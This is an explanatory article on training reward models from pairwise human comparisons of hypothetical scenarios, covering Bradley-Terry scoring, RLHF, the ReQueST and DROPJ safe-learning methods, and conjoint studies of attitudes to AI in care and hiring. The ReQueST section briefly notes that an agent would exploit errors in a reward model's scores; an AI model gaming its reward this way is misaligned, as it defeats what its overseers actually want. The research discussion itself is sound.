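# Eliciting human values for reward models from pairwise comparisons of hypothetical scenarios

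## What is a comparison of imagined situations, and what does a reward model do with it?

A reward model is a learned function that scores options, and AI developers use the scores to train AI systems. They usually fit it to pairwise comparisons, which show a respondent two options and ask which is better or preferred. Most of the time both options exist, as when the respondent reads two chatbot answers. Sometimes the options are hypothetical scenarios, which the respondent judges from a description or a simulation without living through them. Some of these scenarios are AI-mediated situations, in which an AI system provides, decides or shapes something a person experiences. Few respondents have lived in such a situation, and their answers may depend on things other than how good it would be for the people in it.

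Here is a comparison of that sort, with invented details. An 82-year-old woman lives alone and needs help with washing, meals and medicines.

- Week A: A care worker comes every morning. A neighbour and a volunteer each spend an afternoon with her. Older people who live with this arrangement rate their care at 7 out of 10 and their company at 6.
- Week B: An AI system runs the equipment that helps her wash and eat, keeps track of her medicines, and talks with her whenever she likes. Older people who live with this arrangement rate their care at 9 out of 10 and their company at 8.

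Suppose 70 of 100 respondents pick Week A when asked which week is better, although the ratings favour Week B on both counts. We can't tell why from their choices alone. They may distrust the ratings, or think human company matters in a way no rating captures. Or they may accept that she would be better off in Week B but still pick A because a life among machines is strange to them.

A similar split appears in real data, on a smaller scale. Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, had participants imagine themselves in situations such as a father's sudden death, choose whether a human or an AI system should give a caring reply, and then read and rate a reply from the source they had chosen. In the first three studies they chose the human on 57.1%, 57.8% and 62.1% of trials. Yet they rated the AI replies higher, by about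 0.9 of a point on a seven-point scale in the first study and about 0.2 in the third, where the human replies came from a set that earlier researchers had selected for quality. The studies make the care example plausible but support little beyond that, because the participants were recruited online or were students, a short written reply is very different from a week of care, and the AI ratings come only from trials where the participant chose AI.

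### From an answer to a score

A preference label records the answer to one pairwise comparison for use as a training example. It includes the context, the chosen option and the rejected option, but usually nothing about the respondent's reasons. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns against treating these labels like the correct answers in a mathematical dataset. People make these judgements under instructions, within a culture and often in a hurry, and they may reward a confident answer that is wrong.

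The method took its modern form in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). Contractors watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game. They picked the better clip, marked the two as equal, or declined to compare them, typically in three to five seconds. A neural network learned to predict these answers while the agent learned to behave in ways that got a high predicted score. About an hour of human feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a move that is hard to write a reward for by hand.

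Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the general name for training an AI system to score well on a reward model fitted to human judgements. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes how it works for language models. The model first learns to imitate good answers that people have written. People then compare pairs of its own answers, since judging two answers is often much easier than writing an ideal one, and developers fit a reward model to the labels. The language model then produces new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more probable. A penalty limits how far the language model moves from its starting point.

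OpenAI trained InstructGPT's reward model with 33,000 prompts, using a method that was standard around the launch of ChatGPT, according to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). Developers have since added many more rounds of training, some of which base the reward on an automatic check, such as whether a piece of mathematics is right. Comparisons remain useful where no such check exists, as when judging which week is better for the woman in the example.

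To get from labels to scores, developers mostly use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical rule from 1952:

P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores, and σ, the logistic function, turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of one half. The further A's score is above B's, the closer the probability is to 1. Christiano and colleagues liken this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference in points between two players predicts how often one beats the other. Economists call this formula the binary logit, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out.

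Fitting the scores means making the following quantity, the training loss, as small as possible on average over all the labels:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

The loss is near zero when the chosen option scores well above the rejected one, and it grows when the order is wrong. In the care example, write d for the gap r(A) − r(B). Seventy labels contribute −log σ(d) each and thirty contribute −log σ(−d). With no gap at all, the average loss is 0.69. A gap of 3 does worse, at 0.95, because it makes the thirty dissenting answers look nearly impossible. The minimum, 0.61, lies where σ(d) equals the observed share of 0.7, which gives

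d = ln(0.7 / 0.3) = 0.85

So the fitted reward model scores Week A 0.85 above Week B. For the 57.8% in the second study by Wenger and colleagues, the same arithmetic gives a gap of about 0.31 in favour of human replies. A reward model trained instead on which replies got the higher ratings would have scored AI replies above human ones.

The labels determine only the gap of 0.85 between the two scores. Adding the same constant to every score leaves every predicted probability unchanged, so 100.85 and 100 fit exactly as well as 0.85 and 0. The scores therefore can't be used to tell whether either week is a good one, and both might be miserable. This arbitrariness is visible in practice. When Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, ran ten openly available reward models over the same set of one-word answers to the same question,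 the average score was about −30 for one model and about +17 for another. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) accordingly treats a reward model as a proxy built from comparisons and warns against taking its raw score as an absolute utility. It adds that using the Bradley-Terry model does not imply that human values really are a single number.

The gap is also a poor guide to how much better A is, because the labels record which week each person preferred but not how strongly. If a hundred people each found Week A very slightly better, and all said so, the fitted gap would be far larger than 0.85. If seventy strongly preferred Week A and thirty mildly disagreed, the gap would be 0.85 again. For this reason, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* says standard reward learning can act like a hidden social welfare function, a rule for weighing different people's interests that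 nobody openly adopted.

### What the respondent imagines

Imagined material comes in at least three kinds, and it matters which one a respondent has in front of them.

Some comparisons concern an agent's behaviour. In *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019) used a learned simulator to synthesise behaviour that their agent had never shown, including dangerous behaviour, so that a user could judge it before it happened. Their users labelled each step as good, unsafe or neutral, though the researchers note that pairwise comparisons could also be used. In this kind of question, respondents can watch everything they are judging, so they have little to fill in for themselves.

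Other comparisons concern a person's life or circumstances, as the two weeks do. The description gives a few facts, and the respondent fills in the rest, from experience if they have any. Most adults know roughly what a week of poor sleep is like, but hardly any know what it is like to have an AI system's voice keep them company each evening.

An AI system must also make decisions about others. Reddy and colleagues illustrate their method with the trolley problem, in which a driver can let a train run into several people or divert it so that it hits one. Someone who judges by total harm and someone who thinks it wrong to divert harm onto a person will agree about nearly every ordinary situation, such as when one track is empty. Only a rare, imagined case with people on both tracks can show which outlook a respondent holds, however many ordinary situations they label. In the care setting,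 the equivalent might be a town that has human carers for only half of its older residents and an AI system that decides who gets them. The respondent now has to weigh one resident against another, which raises a question of fairness that did not arise when the scenario involved only one woman.

The same facts can appear as a transcript of the AI system talking with the woman, a description of her week, or a decision to assign her to the AI service. A reward model based on a language model takes each of these as text and returns a score. But the scores are comparable only as far as the training data connect them. In the Bradley-Terry model, as *ResponseRank* (2025) explains, scores for a fixed set of items are comparable when chains of comparisons link the items, and for a trained network the comparisons must at least share features. If respondents compared transcripts only with transcripts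 and weeks only with weeks, it would mean very little for a transcript to score higher than a week.

### Which question the respondent answers

"Which is better?" leaves a good deal open. A respondent who looks at the two weeks might be answering any of these:

- What would I choose? The respondent puts herself in the woman's place, with her own tastes, and may also consider her pride or what her children would think.
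- What is good for the person who lives this week? This is a welfare judgement, and it concerns the woman, whatever the respondent would want for herself.
- What is morally right? Someone may hold that a society owes its old people human company even if they would be content without it.
- What feels acceptable? Week B may strike the respondent as cold or eerie before she has formed any view about welfare or duty.

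The same respondent can give different answers to these questions. She might choose A for herself, believe that this particular woman would do better in B, see nothing immoral in either, and still feel uneasy about B. If she is asked only which week is better, she has to choose one of these questions to answer or blend them somehow, and the resulting label is a single A or B.

How much it matters whether people are asked what they would choose or what would make them happier depends on the case. The best data for comparisons of imagined lives come from Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012), who asked people both questions about pairs of imagined options in *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier? What Do You Think You Would Choose?* On average, the two answers agreed 83% of the time. In one pair, one job paid $80,000 a year and allowed about seven and a half hours of sleep a night, while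 the other paid $140,000 and allowed around six. Among Cornell students who saw a difference in happiness, 23% expected to be happier in the job with more sleep but would choose the better-paid one, while only 1% did the reverse. Overall, 69% of these students would choose the better-paid job, but 52% expected to be happier in the other one.

Under the formula above, the students' choice labels give the better-paid job a lead of about 0.83, while their happiness labels give the job with more sleep a lead of about 0.10. Among patients in a Denver waiting room, 12% chose the better-paid job but expected to be happier in the one with more sleep, and 1% did the reverse. The job with more sleep still scored higher on both labels, but its lead was 0.85 on happiness and only 0.36 on choice.

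Benjamin and colleagues found that expected sense of purpose, control over one's life, family happiness and social status helped explain choices beyond what expected happiness explained. On many views, some of these belong to a good life, so the choice answers may not have been mistaken about welfare. But the figures do show that the two questions are not interchangeable, even for jobs that any student can picture.

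Evidence on AI-mediated situations points the same way but is less clear. Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025), in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, asked 556 outsiders to compare replies to other people's experiences. The outsiders preferred the AI replies, even when they knew who or what had written them. Participants in the studies by Wenger and colleagues, who were choosing for themselves, leaned towards humans. However, the outsiders could read the replies they were judging, whereas Wenger's participants had to pick a source before reading anything, so the two groups differed in the information they had as well as in the question they answered.

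Developers usually give annotators written guidelines, which narrow the question somewhat. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that applied work still conflates judgements about whether an option meets a particular norm with preferences that take everything into account. They also argue that adding up the preferences people report may fail to track either welfare or what is normatively acceptable. In the care example, the dataset records the same label whether an annotator thinks Week B is bad for the woman or merely odd.

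### Whatever moved the choice

The difficulty is that a reward model learns whatever influenced the choice. Of the 70 respondents who picked Week A, 40 might believe the woman would be better off with human carers, while the other 30 believe she would be better off in Week B but chose A out of unease. If the 30 who picked B did so for her sake, the respondents split 40 to 60 on her welfare, which would put Week B ahead by 0.41. The reward model puts Week A ahead by 0.85. A different group could produce identical data with all 70 picking A for the woman's sake, and then 0.85 would be the right figure for their welfare judgements.

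Asking more people only gives a more precise estimate of the same mixture. The standard error of the gap is about 0.22 with 100 respondents and about 0.02 with 10,000. In the lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, Lambert lists what goes into the single score, which developers then optimise heavily against: the qualities of the option, the annotator's psychology and culture, the interface, and whatever the framing of the comparison nudged them towards.

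A reward model also applies what it has learned to cases that no respondent judged. It scores a new text by its features, and if respondents mostly reject descriptions in which an AI system provides the care, the presence of an AI system can itself become a feature that lowers the score. Something similar seems to have happened with terms for minority groups. Christian and colleagues had reward models score every word and word fragment in their vocabularies as an answer to a question about the greatest thing ever, and some models gave these terms very low scores. The researchers think the terms probably appeared disproportionately in unsafe or rejected training examples. In the same way, a penalty learned from descriptions of elder care could lower the scores of descriptions of AI tutors or AI-run clinics, about which the respondents had expressed no view.

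Suppose developers use this reward model to train an AI system that advises families on care. Proposals that resemble Week A score higher, so training makes them more frequent, and the system comes to recommend human carers even to a family whose mother would do better in Week B. This is good advice if the 70 were right that human company is worth more than the ratings show. But if 30 of them were reacting to strangeness, or to something else besides welfare that can turn people against an unfamiliar option, the system has learned to recommend worse care for the mother because of their unease.

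## How can a reward model be trained on behaviour that has not happened?

An agent that learns by trial and error has to do something harmful before anyone can mark it as harmful. *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma et al., 2022) describes a conventional agent trained in a game-like arena with a sheer drop at its edge. The agent lost a point for every fall, and even in the best case it fell more than 900 times before it learned to stay clear of the drop. Falls do no damage in a game, but nobody would want to train a car or a care robot by trial and error.

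Another difficulty is that an agent may never encounter rare situations, such as the trolley problem, in training. Asking people about imagined behaviour helps with both difficulties.

*Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023) recounts that researchers had been composing questions about hypothetical behaviour for some years. Reddy and colleagues extended the idea to neural-network reward models and to agents that see images, in settings without a ready-made simulator. The later methods build on their method, ReQueST (reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization).

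### How ReQueST works

Take a racing car seen from above, one of the tasks on which Reddy and colleagues tried the method.

1. An agent drives at random, and a neural network learns from the recordings to predict what the next frame will look like after a given action. This network is the learned simulator. It also gives an estimate of how probable any stretch of driving is.
2. An optimiser uses the simulator to invent a trajectory, which is a sequence of states and actions such as a few seconds of driving.
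3. The user labels each step of the trajectory as good, unsafe or neutral.
4. A group of four networks learns to predict the labels, and their average serves as the reward model.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the user is satisfied with what the reward model predicts.
6. The agent goes into the real environment. It simulates possible futures, finds the one with the highest predicted reward and takes its first action, then plans again.

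The user labels individual steps as good, neutral or unsafe instead of comparing two trajectories, and the researchers assign each label a fixed number. In the racing task, a good step was worth 10, a neutral one 0 and an unsafe one −1. In a navigation task, the values were 1, 0 and −10. If the networks give a step a 30% chance of being good, 50% of being neutral and 20% of being unsafe, it scores 2.8 with the racing numbers and −1.7 with the navigation numbers. The researchers therefore decide how much the user's unsafe labels matter. Pairwise comparisons leave more of this weighing to the respondent.

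### Which hypotheticals the user sees

The optimiser in step 2 looks for trajectories that do well on one of four objectives:

- **High predicted reward.** Some of the behaviour that the reward model scores highly may be bad, and an agent would exploit the error. In the navigation task, early demonstrations ran up and to the right towards a goal, and the reward model wrongly gave high scores to the area beyond it. Invented queries from that area let the user correct the mistake before any agent acted on it.
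- **Low predicted reward.** These trajectories add dangerous states to the data, which ordinary driving rarely reaches. In the racing task, performance suffered most when the researchers left this objective out.
- **Uncertainty.** The four networks disagree most about these trajectories, so a label is likely to change the reward model.
- **Novelty.** These trajectories lie far from everything the user has already labelled.

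An optimiser that pursued only these objectives could produce nonsense, so ReQueST looks for the trajectory τ that maximises

J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

Here J(τ) is the value of the objective, p(τ) is the probability of the trajectory under the learned simulator, and λ sets the weight on plausibility. With λ at zero, the optimiser can produce trajectories that could never occur. At the other extreme, each state must follow from the last as the simulator predicts.

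The best value of λ depended on the task. The navigation task needed λ set to zero, because the agent had to learn about a place it could hardly reach in training. The racing task needed the strictest setting. Even large values of λ produced incomprehensible driving there, so Reddy and colleagues also had to start each trajectory from a real recorded frame.

### Tests with simulated and real people

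In the navigation task, the agent trained in one corner of a square and then started from the opposite corner, beside a trap. ReQueST's reward model detected every unsafe state, while reward models trained on real trajectories detected none. ReQueST's agent never entered the trap, and the other agents failed 75% of the time.

But the researchers built this contrast on purpose, since an agent in the training corner would almost never come across the trap. They also wrote the navigation simulator by hand, so this task did not test whether a simulator can be learned. When evaluated in the training environment, ReQueST did no better than the alternatives and sometimes did worse. All the users were programs that answered from the true reward function, so the tests support the claim that invented questions can cover situations that real behaviour misses, but not that people can judge those situations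 well.

Rahtz and colleagues had twenty contractors spend 160 hours exploring the arena, with instructions to look at everything and not fall off, and used the recordings to train a video simulator. Contractors then spent another ten hours giving feedback on clips generated by the simulator. For each clip, a contractor drew a curve that rose as the agent approached an apple and dropped to its lowest point near the edge. The finished agent ate two of the three apples on average, while the conventional agent ate all three. But its training involved between 3 and 20 times fewer falls than the conventional agent's, and all of them happened while the contractors were exploring.

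The imagined video was often poor. Apples shimmered in and out of view, and long scenes sometimes became a jumble of colours. Contractors had instructions to draw zero both when no apple was in view and when they couldn't tell what was happening. The reward model therefore received the same number in both cases, although only the first is a judgement about the agent's behaviour.

### Comparisons with reasons attached

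In *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models*, Liu, Datta and colleagues (2023) replaced step-by-step labels with pairwise comparisons of whole imagined trajectories, which take the user less effort. Their agent already simulates many possible futures when it plans, so they used those futures for the comparisons. They kept some early, rejected plans as well as the final ones, because people give unreliable labels when two trajectories look nearly the same.

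*Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, July 2026) describes DROPJ, a method in which annotators also give a reason. The researchers returned to the racing car and trained a simulator on 600 recorded episodes. ReQueST uses an optimiser to search for trajectories, but in DROPJ a person drives inside the simulator for about five minutes, sometimes leaving the road on purpose. The method then draws random pairs of short clips from these imagined drives. For each pair, the annotator says whether each clip is safe. The annotator says which clip is better, or that they are equal, only if both are safe.

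The reason enters training through a soft label. An ordinary preference label is 1 if the respondent chose the first option and 0 if they chose the second. A soft label μ can take values in between, and the training loss for one comparison becomes

loss = −μ log σ(d) − (1 − μ) log σ(−d)

where d is the first clip's total score minus the second's. (Models based on regret assume instead that people judge how far the agent's moves fell short of the best ones open to it.) This is the average loss from the care example with μ in place of the 70% share, so the best-fitting gap is

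d = ln(μ / (1 − μ))

Suppose developers use a label of 0.8 for an ordinary preference and 0.95 when the respondent rejects the other clip as unsafe. The first label implies a gap of ln 4 = 1.39 between the two clips' scores, and the second a gap of ln 19 = 2.94. One answer labelled 0.95 moves the scores in the same direction as 95 out of 100 respondents choosing the same clip.

In their main experiments, Kazantzidis and colleagues used these values:

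| Annotator's answers | Soft label | Score gap at the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| First clip safe, second unsafe | 1 | No finite value: a larger gap always lowers the loss |
| Both safe, first better | 0.75 | 1.10 |
| Both safe and equal, or both unsafe | 0.5 | 0 |

When an answer favours the second clip, the label is 0 for safety answers and 0.25 for all others. Plain pairwise training uses 1 and 0 for every choice, so DROPJ leaves safety answers at full strength and weakens the rest. The researchers present a theorem that reward models trained this way put safety first, but their proof shows that safety answers affect the scores more when the reward model's prediction is uncertain, which makes safer driving more likely but doesn't guarantee it.

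Ordinary labels don't record how strongly someone prefers an option. A justification partly makes up for this by indicating that some gaps between the reward model's scores should be larger. The researchers set the weights that determine how much larger.

### What the justifications changed

The main comparison used 500 questions, which took about eight seconds each. Over ten test drives, the car trained with justifications spent less time on the grass than cars trained on plain preferences (p = 0.0036, or p = 0.0215 when the plain preferences allowed ties). It slowed down for bends, where the others often carried on and ran wide. Because of this caution, it scored lower for distance covered than the car trained on plain preferences with ties (p = 0.0058).

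Users also spent much less time waiting with DROPJ. On the researchers' computer, ReQueST took over three minutes to synthesise each clip, or about four hours for the 75 clips used to train one of its best models. The clips from a person's imagined driving were also more varied. With the same kind of labels, they led to better driving than the synthesised clips did, though the evidence is weak (p = 0.06).

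The method depends heavily on correct answers to the safety questions. When the researchers scrambled 60% of the answers to questions where both clips were safe, the car's performance fell only a little. When they corrupted answers to questions that involved an unsafe clip, the car stayed safe to some extent with up to about 10% of them wrong, but its safety collapsed beyond 15%.

A second annotator then answered the DROPJ questions, so agreement could be checked on 600 of them. Among the questions both people answered, they disagreed on only 2% of those with an unsafe clip and 23% of those where both clips were safe. But both skipped 172 of the 600 because the simulator had produced something unrealistic or the case was too ambiguous, so these rates leave out the questions that were hardest to judge. A car trained on the second person's answers also stayed off the grass, which is encouraging,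 though two annotators is a small sample.

In a harder version with potholes and other cars, each hazard had its own weight. With only potholes added, lowering the pothole weight from 1 to 0.95 made the car almost never leave the road but hit more potholes. Lowering the grass weight instead had the opposite effect. With other cars present, the car's behaviour was harder to control through the weights. Slightly lowering the collision weight also made the car hit more potholes, because collisions pushed it into them.

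The reward model also had limits as a measure of safety. Performance stayed competitive when the researchers changed the colour of either the road or the grass, but fell sharply when they changed both. They think the model had learned to link grey with places to stay and green with places to avoid. The annotators had judged whether the car was on the road, but colour was a good enough proxy for that in every clip they saw.

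### When the best question is the strangest

In choosing which pairs to show, Liu and colleagues use a formula that helps explain why informative questions tend to be odd ones. They pick the pair with the largest information gain:

gain = H(answer) − average over r of H(answer given r)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that equals 1 bit for a fair coin and 0 for a certain outcome. Each r is a reward function that might describe what the person wants. The gain is large when every candidate r gives a confident prediction but the predictions differ.

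Suppose two candidates are equally likely in the care example. In the first, people score a week by how well the woman fares, and in the second, by whether humans look after her. Both predict that people will prefer a good week with human carers to a miserable week with no care, so asking about those two weeks would barely help distinguish the candidates. But if the first candidate gives a 95% chance that a person will choose the AI-run Week B over Week A, and the second gives a 95% chance that they will choose Week A, the answer provides 0.71 bits of information on average about which candidate is right. A single choice of Week A raises the probability of the second candidate from 50% to 95%.

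This calculation assumes that people answer the strange question by the same rule as the ordinary one, and just as reliably. The driving experiments give some reason to doubt this, since the annotators skipped so many questions. Those annotators could at least see when a clip had gone wrong. A written description of Week B is clear, so respondents can answer without hesitating even if they have no idea what such a week is like.

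If respondents choose Week A only because Week B is unfamiliar, the calculation still assigns 95% probability to the wrong explanation, that they score weeks by who provides the care. This error would come from the question that the formula rated most informative. Tightening the plausibility constraint in ReQueST wouldn't fix this. The constraint favours trajectories that resemble recorded ones, and there are few recordings of weeks like Week B, so a tighter constraint would mostly remove such weeks from the questions.

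## How are comparisons of imagined AI-mediated situations written and collected?

Week A and Week B differ in who helps the woman wash, who keeps her company, who manages her medicines, and how highly other people rate the arrangement. Any of these differences could lead a respondent to pick Week A. A conjoint experiment separates their effects by randomly varying the features across many versions of each option. Researchers have used it to study imagined hiring systems, AI in medicine and banking, and rules for AI.

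### Building the options

Researchers start by choosing attributes, which are the features that will vary, and levels, which are the values each attribute can take. For the care example, they might vary who provides the care (a human carer or an AI system) and how often something goes wrong with the woman's medicines (once a year or once a month). A computer then creates a complete option, called a profile, by drawing a random level for each attribute. It creates a second profile the same way, and the respondent has to pick one of the two. Respondents repeat this with new pairs, and each person in the three main studies in this section saw between eight and eleven.

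The computer draws each level independently, so AI-run and human-run weeks have the same mix of medicine mistakes, apart from chance differences. If respondents still choose AI-run weeks less often, the stated number of mistakes can't be the reason.

The choice of attributes needs as much care as the random draws. In *From Prompts to Preferences*, Brauner (2026) calls this choice a theoretical act because it commits researchers to a claim about which dimensions matter. If they leave out how much company the woman has, they can't measure its effect, and respondents will each guess how much she has.

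### The average marginal component effect

Researchers usually summarize the answers with the average marginal component effect (AMCE). Molitor, Gosciak and Lindon (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments*, define it as the average change in the probability that respondents choose a profile when one attribute moves from a reference level to another. The average is taken over all combinations of the other attributes. Here are invented answers from 100 people who each judged eight pairs, for a total of 1,600 profiles.

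| Care provided by | Medicine mistakes | Times shown | Times chosen | Share chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human carer | One a year | 400 | 280 | 70% |
| Human carer | One a month | 400 | 200 | 50% |
| AI system | One a year | 400 | 232 | 58% |
| AI system | One a month | 400 | 88 | 22% |

Respondents chose AI-run weeks 40% of the time (the mean of 58% and 22%) and human-run weeks 60% of the time. The AMCE of an AI system relative to a human carer is therefore −20 percentage points. The same calculation for monthly mistakes gives 36% minus 64%, or −28 points.

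An AI system lowers a week's chance of being chosen by 12 percentage points when mistakes are rare and by 28 points when they are common. This difference is an interaction between the two attributes, and it makes the AMCE depend on which profiles the researchers show. If three-quarters of the profiles had only one mistake a year and the four percentages stayed the same, the AMCE would shrink to −16 points.

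The AMCE can also have the opposite sign to the majority's preference. Suppose 60 of the 100 respondents always choose the week with fewer mistakes and break ties in favour of AI care, while the other 40 always choose a human carer when they can. Most respondents prefer AI care when all else is equal, but the AMCE of AI care is −5 points because the minority feels more strongly about who provides the care.

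Molitor and colleagues note that all this assumes that earlier pairs don't change how people answer later ones, and that the order of the profiles within a pair doesn't affect the answer.

### The same answers as a reward model

Researchers can also analyse the answers with a logit model, which gives each attribute level a weight β and adds up the weights to score a profile:

r(x) = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …

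Each x is 1 if the profile has that level and 0 if it doesn't. The Bradley-Terry model turns the gap between two profiles' scores into a probability, so fitting a logit to conjoint answers trains a reward model whose score is a simple sum. Suppose the fitted weights are −0.9 for an AI system and −1.2 for monthly mistakes. An AI-run week with yearly mistakes scores −0.9, a human-run week with monthly mistakes scores −1.2, and the model predicts that 57% of people will choose the AI-run week.

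A reward model based on a language model replaces the sum with a neural network that takes text as input and learns its own features. The sum is cruder and misses interactions between features unless researchers add terms for them. But it lets anyone see how much the presence of an AI system lowers the score, which is hard to do with a large network.

### A test with job applicants

People might want a human involved in an AI system's decisions because a human can catch mistakes, or because they think being judged by a person is part of being treated with respect, however accurate the system is. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) designed a conjoint experiment to distinguish these two reasons in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*

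They recruited 1,919 job seekers in the United States, who each compared eight pairs of imagined hiring systems. For each pair, the job seekers said which system they would prefer to be evaluated by, then rated how acceptable each one was on a five-point scale. The systems varied on six attributes:

- who decides: the AI alone, a human who sees the AI's suggestions, or a human who sees only the applicants that the AI has let through
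- the share of qualified applicants whom the system wrongly rejects: 10%, 20% or 30%
- whether applicants get a meaningful explanation
- whether they can ask for a human evaluation from the start (an opt-out)
- whether a human will look again after a rejection (an appeal)
- whether an independent body audits the system for bias

If applicants want an appeal only because it corrects mistakes, they should value it more when the system makes more mistakes. The researchers therefore tested whether the effect of an appeal grows as wrongful rejections rise from 10% to 30%, and did the same for the other features. A study can easily miss a real change, so finding no significant growth wouldn't show that the effect stayed the same. They decided in advance to call a change negligible only if its whole 90% confidence interval fell within 5 percentage points of zero. Explanations were outside their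 main hypotheses, and they reported those results separately.

| Feature | Effect on the chance of being chosen, in points | Change in that effect as errors rise from 10% to 30% (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| A human decides (either version) | +27.2 | −4.6 (−6.7 to −2.5) |
| Appeal | +15.6 | +0.1 (−2.0 to 2.2) |
| Opt-out | +12.9 | +0.5 (−1.6 to 2.6) |
| Explanation | +12.8 | +1.0 (−1.1 to 3.0) |
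| Bias audit | +6.8 | +1.2 (−0.9 to 3.2) |

Cutting wrongful rejections from 30% to 10% raised the chance of being chosen by 28.5 points, and putting a human in charge of the decision mattered about as much. The value of appeals, opt-outs, explanations and audits hardly changed with the error rate, so all four passed the test. Human decisions failed it. Their advantage was 28.5 points at an error rate of 10%, 28.9 at 20% and 23.9 at 30%, whereas it would have grown with the error rate if it came from correcting errors.

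That last drop may be due to the scale used to measure it. It is statistically significant in percentage points (p < 0.001) but not in the logit model (p = 0.21), which uses scores like those of a reward model. The same gap in scores produces a smaller difference in percentage points when people rarely choose an option. A reward model fitted to these labels could therefore give a human decision the same value at every error rate and still fit the data about as well.

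Another result doesn't fit well with the error-correction account. Applicants preferred, by 3 points, a human who sees the AI's suggestions to one who sees only the applicants the AI has let through. Only the first human can accept someone the AI would have rejected, yet the preference didn't grow with the error rate.

The study is strong evidence against the idea that applicants value these features simply in proportion to the mistakes they might fix, but it doesn't rule out error correction as a reason for valuing them. Respondents knew that an appeal was available but not how well it worked, and Wang and colleagues point out that people may trust appeals less as the error rate rises. Respondents may also have taken the offer of an appeal as a sign that the system was better than its stated error rate. Either inference could hide an increase in the value of correcting mistakes. The lowest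 error rate was 10%, so the data can't show whether anyone would want an appeal against a system that never errs.

### Ethical principles and rules for AI

In *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics*, Carroll, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked more generally what people want from AI systems. They ran a discrete choice experiment, which is what economists and marketing researchers call this kind of conjoint, with 829 participants in the United States, China, Germany and Australia. Each participant imagined the same setting throughout: medical treatment, a bank loan or education. They made 11 choices, each between two AI systems, and each system had four principles from a list of 11.

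Privacy had the largest weight in the logit model at 0.23, followed by justice and fairness at 0.18 and transparency at 0.16. Solidarity was the baseline at zero, and sustainability's weight was no higher. The weights varied by setting and country. Avoiding harm gained weight in medicine, and fairness had the largest weight for loans. Privacy had a weight of 0.37 in Australia and only 0.08 in China.

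These weights are small. If two systems differ only in that one lists privacy and the other lists solidarity, the model predicts that 56% of people would choose the one that lists privacy. Its average training loss works out to 0.675 per choice, compared with 0.693 for a model that gives every system the same score, so knowing the principles barely helps to predict what people chose.

The researchers also sorted participants into groups with similar answers. In the largest group, with 47% of participants, only responsibility had a weight clearly above zero. The researchers call this group ethically disengaged and suggest that its members may rely on institutions to oversee AI. That's possible, but people would also produce weights near zero if they clicked more or less at random or found a phrase about solidarity in a bank's AI system too vague to act on.

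Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries about AI regulation. Respondents compared proposals that differed in their aim, who would write the rules, and whether the rules would be national or international. They were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal that put people's safety first than one that put innovation first. They also preferred governments to technology firms as rule-writers, and international rules to national ones, but these preferences were only about a quarter as strong.

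In all three studies, researchers asked people which option they preferred and did not ask them to judge welfare. A reward model trained on these labels would therefore learn what people want or support.

### Writing the two descriptions

When one option is described in more detail, respondents have to imagine more of the other. A reward model that takes the text as input may also learn to reward detail itself. Lundgren and Tallberg therefore kept their labels parallel, neutral and about equally long. Before each set of choices, respondents read about the benefits and risks of AI in that area, also at comparable length, partly so that "innovation" would be as concrete to them as "safety". The two weeks in the care example would fail this standard because Week A has a care worker, a neighbour and a volunteer, while Week B has "equipment".

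Carroll and colleagues also avoided wording that might make an AI system sound like a person with intentions. For example, they described a system as "designed to be fair in operation" rather than simply "fair". They first asked participants to describe how they would think and feel in the situation. This probably helped people take the scenario seriously, but it may also have made their feelings about AI influence their choices more.

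Most conjoint studies present the options in a table, which makes them easy to compare but encourages people to look at one or two rows and ignore the rest. Descriptions in prose or pictures are closer to how people encounter real situations. Brauner built a tool that has AI models write or draw each option, and tested it on 55 people with pictures of care robots. The robot's size and way of moving accounted for about 70% of the differences in preference. Participants gave the pictures an average of 4.75 out of 5 for clarity, but only 3.98 when asked whether they could imagine the technology in their own lives.

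Everyone who gets a given profile sees the same generated picture, so an odd expression or a cosy lamp affects all their answers in the same direction, and a larger sample won't average out the effect. Using several pictures per profile would help, as would checking them by hand.

The order of the options also affects the results. Suppose 70% of people prefer Week A, but a fifth of respondents don't read the options and always click on the left. If Week A is always on the left, it gets 76% of the choices, and the score gap is 1.15 instead of the 0.85 it would be if everyone read. If a computer shuffles the sides, Week A gets 66% and the gap falls to 0.66. Shuffling turns a bias towards one option into noise that pulls the scores closer together. Wang and colleagues also shuffled the order of the rows, and found that controlling for position changed each effect by at most 0.1 percentage points.

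Attention checks can remove some of this noise. In the hiring study, 92% of respondents correctly recalled that the error rate had varied, and excluding the rest changed each attribute's effect by at most 0.3 points. Lundgren and Tallberg hid an instruction to select only "Radio" and "TikTok" in a question about news sources. They kept the people who missed it in their main analysis, then checked that the results held without them. Such checks detect people who aren't reading, but a respondent who passes them may still not know what a week of AI care would be like.

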